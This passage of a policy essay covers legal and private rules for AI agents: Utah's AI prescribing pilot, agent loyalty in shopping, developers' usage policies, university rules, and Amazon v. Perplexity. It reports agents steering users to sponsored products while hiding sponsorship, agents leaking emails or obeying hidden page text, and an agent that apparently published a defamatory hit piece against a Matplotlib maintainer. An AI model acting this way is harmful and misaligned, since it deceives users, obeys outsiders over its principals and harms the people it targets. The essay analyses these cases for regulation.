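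Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the Utah system is a device under the FDA's own guidance. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article that also describes the system as probably a device and predicts that "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Their reply is partly persuasive, since a doctor's decision to renew a prescription has never needed federal approval. But they are treating the software as a practitioner, a role that existing law gives to licensed people. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* cites federal misbranding laws that require a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Bressman adds that a bill pending in Congress would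 let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law does not clearly allow it.

The FDA has not settled the question. A spokesperson told the Inquirer in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging innovation. So the exemption may well have left this software under the device rules, as its drafters intended, but with no visible effect on the trial.

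The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected for more practical reasons. On 20 April it complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a fair answer for Phase One, but it relies on the software not yet acting on its own.

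Doctronic's software apparently still did not renew prescriptions on its own seven months in. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying there were still "doctors in the loop". In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That standard is generous because it counts a renewal as sound even if one doctor wanted more information first. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also found 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious, and the company says it can tune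 the system to approve more.

After about three months, Utah's AI office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. These results are encouraging for software whose recommendations a doctor checks, but they are weaker evidence about renewals that nobody checks in advance, because the doctors caught the doubtful ones before they reached a pharmacy. Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

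### The argument for disclosure

Explaining a ranking to a shopper and explaining a recommendation to a doctor rest on much the same argument:

1. The chooser receives the explanation.
2. The chooser has the time and skill to understand it.
3. The chooser can see the alternatives and take one of them.
4. The chooser wants what is best for whoever bears the consequences.
5. So an explanation given to the chooser protects whoever bears the consequences.

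For a shopper, premise 4 is too obvious to state, because the shopper pays for the printer and then has to use it. The conclusion is then the familiar idea that disclosure to choosers protects them. In medicine, the chooser and the person at risk were always different people, so the law relied on licences and professional duties to make doctors act in their patients' interests.

If the human principal is still supposed to choose, an agent undermines the first three premises. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a consumer may never see the options the agent rejected or how it reached its decision. An explanation of the ranking then arrives too late or not at all, and the consumer has no list from which to pick something else.

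The natural reply is to treat the agent as the chooser. It receives every explanation a platform publishes, and it can read all the terms, compare two hundred printers and check whether the best-reviewed seller opened its account last week. A good agent satisfies the first three premises better than almost any human shopper, and it can be the attentive reader that some rules assume.

This reply seems right, but it makes the whole argument depend on premise 4. The agent does not pay for the printer. Like the doctor, it chooses for somebody else, but unlike the doctor, it has no licence and owes no professional duty. Disclosure protects the principal only if the agent is loyal, meaning that it puts the principal's interests ahead of those of its developer, the seller and everyone else.

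### Developers with something to sell

An agent's developer can profit from the agent's choices. Amazon's "Buy for Me", launched in April 2025, buys products from other shops' websites when Amazon does not stock them, without the customer leaving the Amazon app. This gives Amazon data about purchases from its competitors. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon does not tell customers how its agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its advertising relationships affect the result. They show that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but do not provide evidence that it does so.

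*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites an experiment by Wu and others (2026) on 23 models that gave shopping advice. Most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when the system prompt told them to. In doing so, they obeyed whoever wrote the system prompt, which is usually the company offering the agent rather than its user. A user who receives a recommendation can still look elsewhere before buying, but loses that chance when an agent with a payment card makes the purchase.

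More disclosure might help a little. The DRCF warns that undisclosed partnerships may shape an agent's choices and suggests that disclosures could empower consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements already call for disclosure of connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to agents, but question how regulators will enforce them when the agent acts without involving the consumer. Even if a notice discloses that the agent earns commissions, the office manager still has to be careful about its choices, which is the work the manager wanted to avoid by handing over the errand.

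Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop agents or offer them to users, starting with sensitive fields such as health care and finance. A company would have to disclose its commercial ties and could not let its agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. (A draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, contains a similar ban.) They concede that lawsuits by users would not be enough to enforce the duty, because users cannot see the steering and each loss is usually small.

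### Sellers who write for agents

Even when the developer is loyal to the user, outsiders can influence the agent. Cheong and colleagues compare this to a broker who secretly favours the other side in exchange for a bribe or future business. Outsiders can influence an agent without a bribe, because it cannot reliably verify who its legitimate user is and it processes the user's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same stream of text. Developers train models to rank some instructions above others, but failures persist. In one set of cases that Cheong and colleagues cite, agents disclosed 124 emails with sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.

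The example shows that the weakness exists outside shopping, and a product description is an obvious place to exploit it. But the agents in the example were handling mail, so it doesn't show how often a seller could win a sale this way. Sellers could also influence agents without hidden commands, by writing descriptions that suit the way agents compare products, as they have long done for search engines. It will be hard to tell helpful information from manipulation in such descriptions.

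This also weakens the claim that agents read disclosures better than people, because an agent that reads everything on a page also reads whatever the seller put there to influence it.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that agents cannot currently meet a duty of loyalty because the model's trainer, the host, the application's developer and the user all shape an agent's behaviour. This is a strong objection to expecting loyalty from the software, but it has less force against Genasci Smith and colleagues, who place the duty on companies. A company can refuse commissions and test its agent against manipulative listings, even if it cannot guarantee the result of every purchase.

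### The printer at the top of the list

Suppose the marketplace offers two equally good printers for 289 and 219 euros, and the agent buys the dearer one. What the Digital Services Act does about it depends on who influenced the choice:

| Who influenced the agent | How | Effect of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, through its ranking | Puts the dearer printer first because its seller paid | Article 27 requires an explanation if payment is a main parameter; the agent may read it, the manager probably won't |
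| Marketplace, through its interface | Hides text on the page that steers agents | Article 25 probably forbids it |
| Seller | Addresses instructions to agents in its product description | Neither article binds the seller |
| Agent's developer | Earns a commission on the dearer printer | Neither article binds the developer, which is not acting as an online platform |

In every case the agent has followed its instruction, because 289 euros is under the limit of 300. The manager gets a working printer and has no reason to complain. (Whether the purchase binds the company is a separate question of contract law.)

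The company could require the agent to submit a shortlist before buying. That would turn the agent's choice back into a recommendation, and it would help if the cheaper printer were on the list. But the agent also decides what goes on the list. If the seller's text or the developer's commission has led it to leave out the cheaper printer, the manager will have only three expensive ones to choose from.

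## Acceptable-use policies of AI developers and employers

The company using the office agent must also follow private rules. The developer of the agent's model sets an acceptable-use policy for customers, and many employers and universities set their own for staff and students. A developer can rewrite its policy in weeks, so these rules may fit agents better than legislation does.

Most acceptable-use policies depend on the word "use", which implies a person with a purpose and a tool that serves it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) sorted its rules by "who can use our products and for what purposes". This works for a chatbot, because someone who requests a phishing email usually wants one.

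A person using an agent chooses the goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Suppose a company asks its office agent to get a refund from a shop, and the agent posts a false review of the shop to speed up the refund. The company used the agent to get a refund, but whether it also used the agent to post a false review depends on whether "use" includes every step the agent took.

### What the developers' policies cover

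Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy's lists of banned conduct start with the words "using our products or services to", which can describe an intention or merely a result.

Anthropic has tightened its wording on agents in stages. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on agentic use that took effect that September. In May 2026 the clause on agents, as ConductAtlas recorded it, stated only that agentic use cases "must still comply with the Usage Policy", without specifying who had to ensure this. Under the current text, users "are responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply, including for actions taken through "tools, browsers, or connected systems". A help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*,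 gives examples of what users must not have agents do, such as spamming crisis helplines or getting into another person's account with stored credentials.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention agents, but one change in wording is important for them. The previous version restricted automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*. The new one restricts high-stakes "actions", which it says include "transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. It lists areas including employment, housing, education and credit.

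OpenAI covers agents in a separate contract, its *Service terms* (2026), which has a section on "dots", the company's autonomous agents. ConductAtlas dates the section to 30 September. Customers are responsible for the actions dots take and the content dots share "on your behalf", and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. OpenAI's earlier guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), already told users not to automate stock trades.

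Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three and the least suited to agents, since most of its bans concern "generating or distributing content". Its list of forbidden content includes automated decisions about people's jobs or housing made without human supervision, so the rule, read literally, forbids content that makes such decisions. The general bans on illegal activity and deception still cover many harmful actions. Google Cloud's separate *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* use "AI Agent" as a defined term.

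All three companies enforce their policies against accounts. Anthropic monitors use and may warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. Its software also blocks some outputs in real time. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and customers can appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a mix of automated detection and human review. These measures suit chatbots well because a blocked answer does no harm, but closing a customer's account does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email.

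### Who has broken the policy

An agent cannot break a usage policy, because it never agreed to one. If anyone has, it is a person or an organisation. Four versions of the printer errand show how far the three developers' terms agree on who that is:

| What happens | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager orders a false review of the shop | Company in breach | Company in breach | Company in breach |
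| The manager asks for a refund, and the agent posts a false review | Company in breach | Company responsible, but perhaps not in breach | Unclear |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent email the customer list to a stranger | Company in breach on a literal reading | Doubtful | Unclear |
| The agent works all night with nobody watching, and nothing goes wrong | No breach outside high-risk uses | Possible breach | No breach |

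The manager who orders a false review has a forbidden purpose, and the older idea of use works perfectly well.

When the manager asks only for the refund, whether the company has broken the rules depends on each policy's wording. Anthropic's clause required the company to ensure that its agent complied, and the agent did not. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services "for" deceit, which the company never intended, but its service terms make the company responsible for what the agent did. "Responsible" could mean that the company has broken the rule or only that it must bear the consequences. Google's policy has no clause attributing the agent's actions to the customer, and several of its bans apply only to people who act "in order to deceive".

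Anthropic's rule is strict, because a customer who sets sensible limits still breaks it if the agent unexpectedly violates the policy. Strictness makes sense in that the customer decides which accounts, payment cards and instructions the agent gets. But the customer did not train the model and cannot correct it, while the developer can correct it for every customer at once. A flaw in the developer's model can therefore put a customer in breach of the developer's policy, and the policies do not promise that the model will follow the same rules. Responsibility is even less clear when a company buys its agent from a vendor, because Anthropic's clause covers both the vendor that built the agent and the company that deployed it without dividing responsibility between them.

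The policies fit the hidden text worst. Anthropic forbids prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to make a model misbehave, but its policy applies to people who submit inputs to its products. It is unclear whether a stranger who leaves text on a web page submits an input, since the text reaches the model only because the agent of the company using it fetched the page. Even if the stranger counts as a user, they may have no account to suspend, and the only account Anthropic can be sure of finding belongs to the company that was attacked. OpenAI's wording is more favorable to that company, perhaps by accident, because an email that an attacker caused is hard to describe as content shared on the company's behalf.

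Anthropic does not generally require customers to supervise an agent. It requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk recommendations before anyone acts on them, and someone able to stop machinery that could injure people. Neither requirement covers an agent buying printers overnight. OpenAI requires "appropriate" oversight of every task, so a customer who never checks on the agent may be in breach before anything goes wrong. How much oversight is appropriate will probably become clear only after an accident.

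### The forty applicants again

Anthropic's list of high-risk areas includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". The policy applies whatever purpose the vendor stated, so it covers even the inbox agent that probably falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. If that agent runs on one of Anthropic's models, a qualified person should have reviewed the thirty rejections first, and the company is responsible because no one did. The applicants should also have been told that AI was involved.

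As written, a private policy protects these applicants better than the legislation does. The policy has an exception for carrying out a decision that a person has already made, or for applying a fixed rule that leaves nothing to the model's judgement. A manager can therefore have the agent reject every applicant without a driving licence. The larger weakness is that applicants have no evident way to enforce a contract between Anthropic and its customer. Anthropic would have to notice the rejections itself and decide that they justified losing the customer.

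### Three clauses in workplace and university policies

University policies are good examples of institutional rules because they are public, and several bind staff as well as students. They commonly bar users from giving AI tools confidential data, require them to check the output before using it, and hold them responsible for the result.

Brooklyn College (2026) has a strict rule that confidential data must not be "entered, shared, or processed" with any generative AI platform, including licensed ones and AI-assisted browsers. "Entered" describes a person who pastes a student's record into a chat window and could decide not to. An agent with standing access to a mailbox fetches the record itself, perhaps while looking for something else. The rule still applies because "processed" is broad enough to cover this, but the employee no longer decides whether to paste the record.

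The decision now comes earlier, when someone gives the agent access. University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* warns that agents need almost full access to a person's browser, computer and cloud files, including legally protected student and health data. An employee who follows Brooklyn College's rule can hardly connect an agent to a mailbox. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) announced a ban on such browsers, even on private devices connected to the university's network. The ban is crude, but it applies while a person can still choose whether to give an agent access.

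Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) requires students to verify all AI output "before incorporating it into your work". This rule depends on students having time to check the output before it is used. The policy defines an AI tool as software that produces or transforms content in response to a prompt or input, so it covers an agent that writes an essay. If the agent also submits the essay, the student breaks the rule without having had a chance to follow it. Some agent actions, such as deleting a folder, produce no content to check.

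The responsibility clause applies to agents better than the other clauses do. Under Yeshiva University's policy, students are responsible for everything submitted under their names, regardless of who or what submitted it. The policy also states that responsibility "cannot be delegated to an AI system". With a chatbot, this clause supports the one on checking, because people read a draft more carefully if they will have to answer for it. If an agent acts before anyone can read anything, the clause mainly determines who is blamed.

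Some institutions now name AI agents in their rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of USU, a US university, lists "agentic AI" among the systems it covers. It also lists "agents" among the people it binds, alongside contractors and vendors, but there the word means human representatives. Listing agentic AI makes clear that the policy applies to it, but adds no guidance on what people should do differently when using it.

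University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory last updated in June 2026, goes further. Staff and students should:

- give an agent only the minimum access that its task needs
- keep it out of active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance and research systems
- watch it closely and stop it if it visits unexpected sites or makes unintended changes
- send custom agents for internal use through IT review before deployment

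These instructions concern access and actions, so they keep their object when no one reads an output. The weak one is the instruction to watch closely, since it uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save. (Whether people can follow an agent at its own pace is a separate difficulty.)

### Agents that take courses

In early 2026 the company Companion.AI advertised Einstein, an agent for students. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*, the company promised on its website that Einstein would log in every day to Canvas, a widely used online learning platform, and would watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. The founder, Advait Paliwal, called it "OpenClaw as a student", after a popular open-source program that runs agents on people's own computers. Futurism was not sure Einstein could do all this.

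In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes giving Perplexity's Comet browser access to a test account on Canvas, where it "jumped right into completing quizzes". McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* explains that AI browsers can open a quiz, select the answers and submit them without further input from the student.

The student's case is the easiest of the four because existing rules already forbid what the student ordered. At Yeshiva University, students may not use AI on an assignment unless the professor has allowed it in writing. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, and Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. A student who has an agent complete a quiz can therefore breach both the university's policy and the developer's.

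The rules apply to agents, but enforcing them depends on noticing a breach. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warned that agents can pose as a standard browser such as Chrome, and that colleges found Canvas's tools unable to identify or block them. McMaster University also considers agent activity undetectable in its own learning system and in others. Foothill College sought a joint request for Canvas's owner, Instructure, to detect agents and prevent them from logging in. A user proposed the same thing in a Canvas forum post, *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, and complained that an earlier proposal had been labeled "Will Not Consider".

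Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* reports that the Einstein site went down and that Paliwal had received a cease-and-desist demand from the firm that manages the licensing of Albert Einstein's name. The site apparently did not go down because of any rule on cheating. Trademark law, unlike the academic rules, involved a visible breach and an owner with a reason to pursue it.

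Universities can still change what counts as evidence. Yeshiva University does not accept an AI detector's result as sufficient proof. Instructors there may require students to keep drafts and version histories, and may question them in person about their work. Drafts are good evidence against a student who pasted in a chatbot's essay, but weaker against one who used an agent that can open the word processor and type the essay over several evenings. Questioning students in person works equally well in both cases, but a lecturer with two hundred students cannot question many of them.

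### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves the opening of Shambaugh's first account, in which he explains that coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers therefore required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes.

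In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, proposed a change to Matplotlib. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the change as a response to a task labelled "Good first issue", for a minor speed improvement. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Scott Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

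In the post, which ran to about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, speculated that the rejection came from insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to support a charge of hypocrisy and had searched the internet for personal information. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

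The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reconstructs the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked for 59 hours straight, at regular intervals day and night, and published the hit piece eight hours in. For six days nobody admitted to running it. Then the operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a social experiment.

The operator's account, which The Shamblog quotes at length, describes an unsupervised agent. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the attack before it went online, and responded to complaints about it by telling the agent to "act more professional". A file of standing instructions called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand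 down", but also told it not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator no longer knew when some of the lines had appeared.

None of this is proven, since the operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are only his estimates, and he was the post's target. The 59 hours of unbroken activity and the speed at which long posts appeared support the explanation he favours, but they fit almost as well with an operator who gave one hostile instruction and then left the agent alone.

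### Which rules touched the case, and whom they reached

Matplotlib's own rule applied and served its limited purpose of keeping the code out. On 23 February, Golin (2026) posted a copy of the project's policy in a proposal for another project to adopt it. That copy makes it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content through bots or agents. The current version, in Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, lists any direct interaction by agents as unacceptable and adds an AI disclosure to the form for proposed changes. The maintainers can ban an account or report it to GitHub, but they have no power over a blog.

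GitHub's terms did apply, because the blog's address was on its hosting service. Under the version that took effect in April 2026, only a human may create an account. That human may set one up for a machine, but is then "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". This rule for agents is as clear as any in this area. Yet an ordinary free account requires only a valid email address, not a real name, so GitHub need not know who the responsible person is.

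The developers' policies would have covered the attack as well. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force at the time, banned harassment and defamation, and Anthropic and Google also ban harassment. But by the operator's account, the attack was a forbidden means to a lawful goal, and the policies differ most on such cases. Anthropic had also not yet adopted the clause that makes users responsible for their agents' actions. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing. If one company had closed the operator's account, the agent could still have used the other companies' models. Shambaugh points out that people can also run open models on their own computers, where no developer monitors their use.

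For six days, Shambaugh could contact the agent, which answered comments, and GitHub, which could act on the account. After that, Shambaugh could also contact the agent's anonymous operator, and asked them to shut it down. The account then became inactive, and no identifiable person ever took responsibility for the post.

In the same affair, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never given, because a senior reporter had used AI to generate them. The site withdrew the article and apologised, and the reporter took responsibility by name. In both cases an AI tool had produced false statements about Shambaugh, but the reporter had an employer, a byline and a reputation to lose. Shambaugh concludes that policy needs to make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce both. Traceability matters more here, because GitHub's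 terms already contained a form of operator liability.

### Rewriting "review all AI output before use"

A typical workplace policy tells employees to review all AI output before use. For an agent, the sentence covers both too much and too little. The office agent may read sixty product pages and write itself pages of notes that nobody needs to see, while the deletion of a file produces no output in the ordinary sense. A version for actions might run:

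> A named employee must see and approve the exact action before an agent spends money, sends or publishes anything outside the organisation, deletes data or submits work in someone's name. The agent may use only the accounts and files that this employee has listed for the task.

If a manager must approve the printer purchase, they see the model, the seller and the price of 289 euros before the company pays, and can refuse. As with a shortlist, though, they may never see the cheaper printer that the agent passed over. Approving the refund emails is more tedious. If the shop's support employee answers seven times, the manager has to approve seven emails, and by the fifth will probably approve without reading. A company could allow routine replies in a conversation that the manager has already approved, but the agent might concede something important in one of them.

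The clause does not fully protect against hidden instructions on web pages. If hidden text makes the agent try to email the customer list to a stranger, the manager sees the email and stops it. But an agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains the data, and few employees would recognise this as sending anything because it looks like browsing. The second sentence of the clause helps. An agent that buys printers does not need the customer list, so its list of files should not include it. For agents that do need confidential files, the clause needs a third sentence: "An agent with access to confidential data may open only websites that the organisation has approved."

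In the case of the forty applications, the clause holds the thirty rejection emails until the manager approves them, but the manager can do so without opening a single CV. Approval of "the exact action" is too narrow here, because the emails can look fine even when the ranking behind them is wrong. Anthropic requires a meaningful review by a qualified person with authority to change the result. That requirement is better for decisions about people, and an employer would do well to add it.

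If an employee had run MJ Rathbun at work, they would have breached the clause as soon as they typed "You respond, dont ask me", even if the agent never insulted anyone. The employer could therefore have enforced the rule before anyone was harmed. The clause would not have bound the real operator, who as far as anyone knows was acting alone and had no employer to enforce it.

Human approval alone would not satisfy the maintainers who receive the work, because they cannot see whether anyone gave it. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another Python project, requires a human both to check the generated code and to submit it. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches programming, allows no contributions by agents. On the mailing list where Golin proposed adopting Matplotlib's rule, another participant objected that a person might write the code and sensibly let a bot describe and submit it. Golin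 replied that automated submission has no human in the loop. The objection is reasonable for a careful contributor, but a volunteer with a queue of proposals has no easy way to tell who was careful.

The approval clause does not prevent cheating in a university course, because a student could comply with it fully by reviewing and approving each quiz answer the agent chose. Approval is enough when an agent finds a printer for a company to buy, since the company wants the printer and doesn't care who found it, but a quiz is useful to the college only if the student worked out the answers.

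## Access to websites: platform terms and hacking law

A manager can approve every step of the printer purchase, but only on the company's behalf, and the owner of the shop's website may not want agents there. In the United States, website owners who want to keep software out have relied on their terms of use, which are a contract with users, and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. How the CFAA applies depends on the meaning of "access". In 2026, a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity required an appeals court to consider who accesses a website when an agent shops there.

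### Entering a computer, and having permission to

Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding national security or financial information. In 1996 it widened the law to cover any "protected computer", a term that now includes computers used in interstate commerce and so practically every commercial website. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but businesses can also sue under it. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, they must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or by exceeding that authorization, that the defendant obtained information that way, and that the loss reached at least $5,000 within a year.

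Hacking law separately requires that someone access a computer and that the person lack authorization. The older cases were mostly about authorization, since it was usually obvious who had accessed the computer.

The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), describing access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, people with permission to use a computer break the law if they take information from areas that are off limits to them, but not if they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. The justices did not want to turn everyone who ignores a website's terms into a criminal, and IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes their warning about penalties for "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer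 activity". A year later, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization.

Many violations of a website's terms are therefore not hacking. A customer who resells a printer despite a shop's ban on resale has breached a contract and may lose their account, but has not hacked the shop's website.

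Private accounts are harder, because a password limits who may enter. The Ninth Circuit's leading case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), concerned a company whose website gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, Power ran a promotional campaign that caused messages to go to their friends inside Facebook. The court held Power liable because it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Power could at first have taken its users' consent as permission, but not after Facebook objected.

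When an agent shops in someone's account, the facts look a lot like those in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In both, the account holder agrees, the platform objects, and a third company's software uses the account.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent that the court calls the Assistant. Suppose a user asks it to find a printer on Amazon:

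1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers work out where to click, but the requests to Amazon come from the user's machine.

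Browsers also send websites a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed an active agent and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon alleges that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

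According to Amazon's letter of 31 October 2025 (Amazon, 2025), Perplexity had once bought goods through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had reached terms. Amazon found Comet's agent in the store in August 2025 and sued in November.

### An injunction that never took effect

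On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had described the decision as a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, which was decided on the same distinction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that she also mentioned Amazon's letters telling Perplexity to stop.

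The order barred Perplexity from letting its agents into Amazon's protected systems and from opening new accounts or using existing ones to give them access. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney gave the company seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit for relief, and that court put the order on hold during the appeal. The injunction never took effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

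At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the dispute was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, whereas the Assistant navigates them by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers.

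### The Ninth Circuit's argument, premise by premise

On 4 August the three judges sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Their argument, with its steps separated, runs:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation.
2. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it.
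4. Perplexity's servers do not enter Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicates with them.
5. So the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges relied for the fourth premise on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and others. Judge Smith set *Power Ventures* aside because the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it had permission. A case that Perplexity cited did not fit either, because it involved a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to users, while the Assistant appears to do more than record.

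The first two premises rule out the Assistant but not the user or Perplexity, since both are legal persons and either could use a tool to enter a computer. The fourth premise alone cannot settle which of them did. A criminal who secretly controls a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank has surely accessed the bank's computer, even if the criminal's own machine never contacted it. Perplexity's position is different because the user asked for the purchase. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the user's instruction to buy a printer matters more than Perplexity's instructions on where to click. That seems right for a single purchase from a named shop.

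The judges' second reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was hacking Amazon, customers who shopped with Comet might be guilty of helping, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose them to prosecution.

Amazon also sued under California's computer crime law, and the opinion is less convincing on that claim. The law covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause every click. The judges conceded that the California definition might be broader, but answered only that the user is still the one who accesses Amazon.

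The court did not decide whether Perplexity had permission. The ruling therefore does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a website owner's refusal, and *Power Ventures* remains good law for any company that does enter a platform's computers.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as Yona reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

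### An agent in the developer's cloud

Many agents do not run on the user's computer. Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). When Muse opens a page on Amazon, Meta's computer requests it. The fourth premise then fails, and the developer is more exposed than Perplexity was. Amazon had also asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined, much as Power refused to heed Facebook's letter.

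Meta could still argue that if the user's direction is what counts, the location of the machine should matter little. When an office worker uses a rented desktop that runs in a data centre, nobody thinks that the data centre's owner visits the websites the worker opens. But that worker chooses each click, unlike a Muse user. Of the variants in which an agent uses the customer's own account, this is the one in which a court could most easily find that the developer has gained entry.

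### An agent that works while the user sleeps

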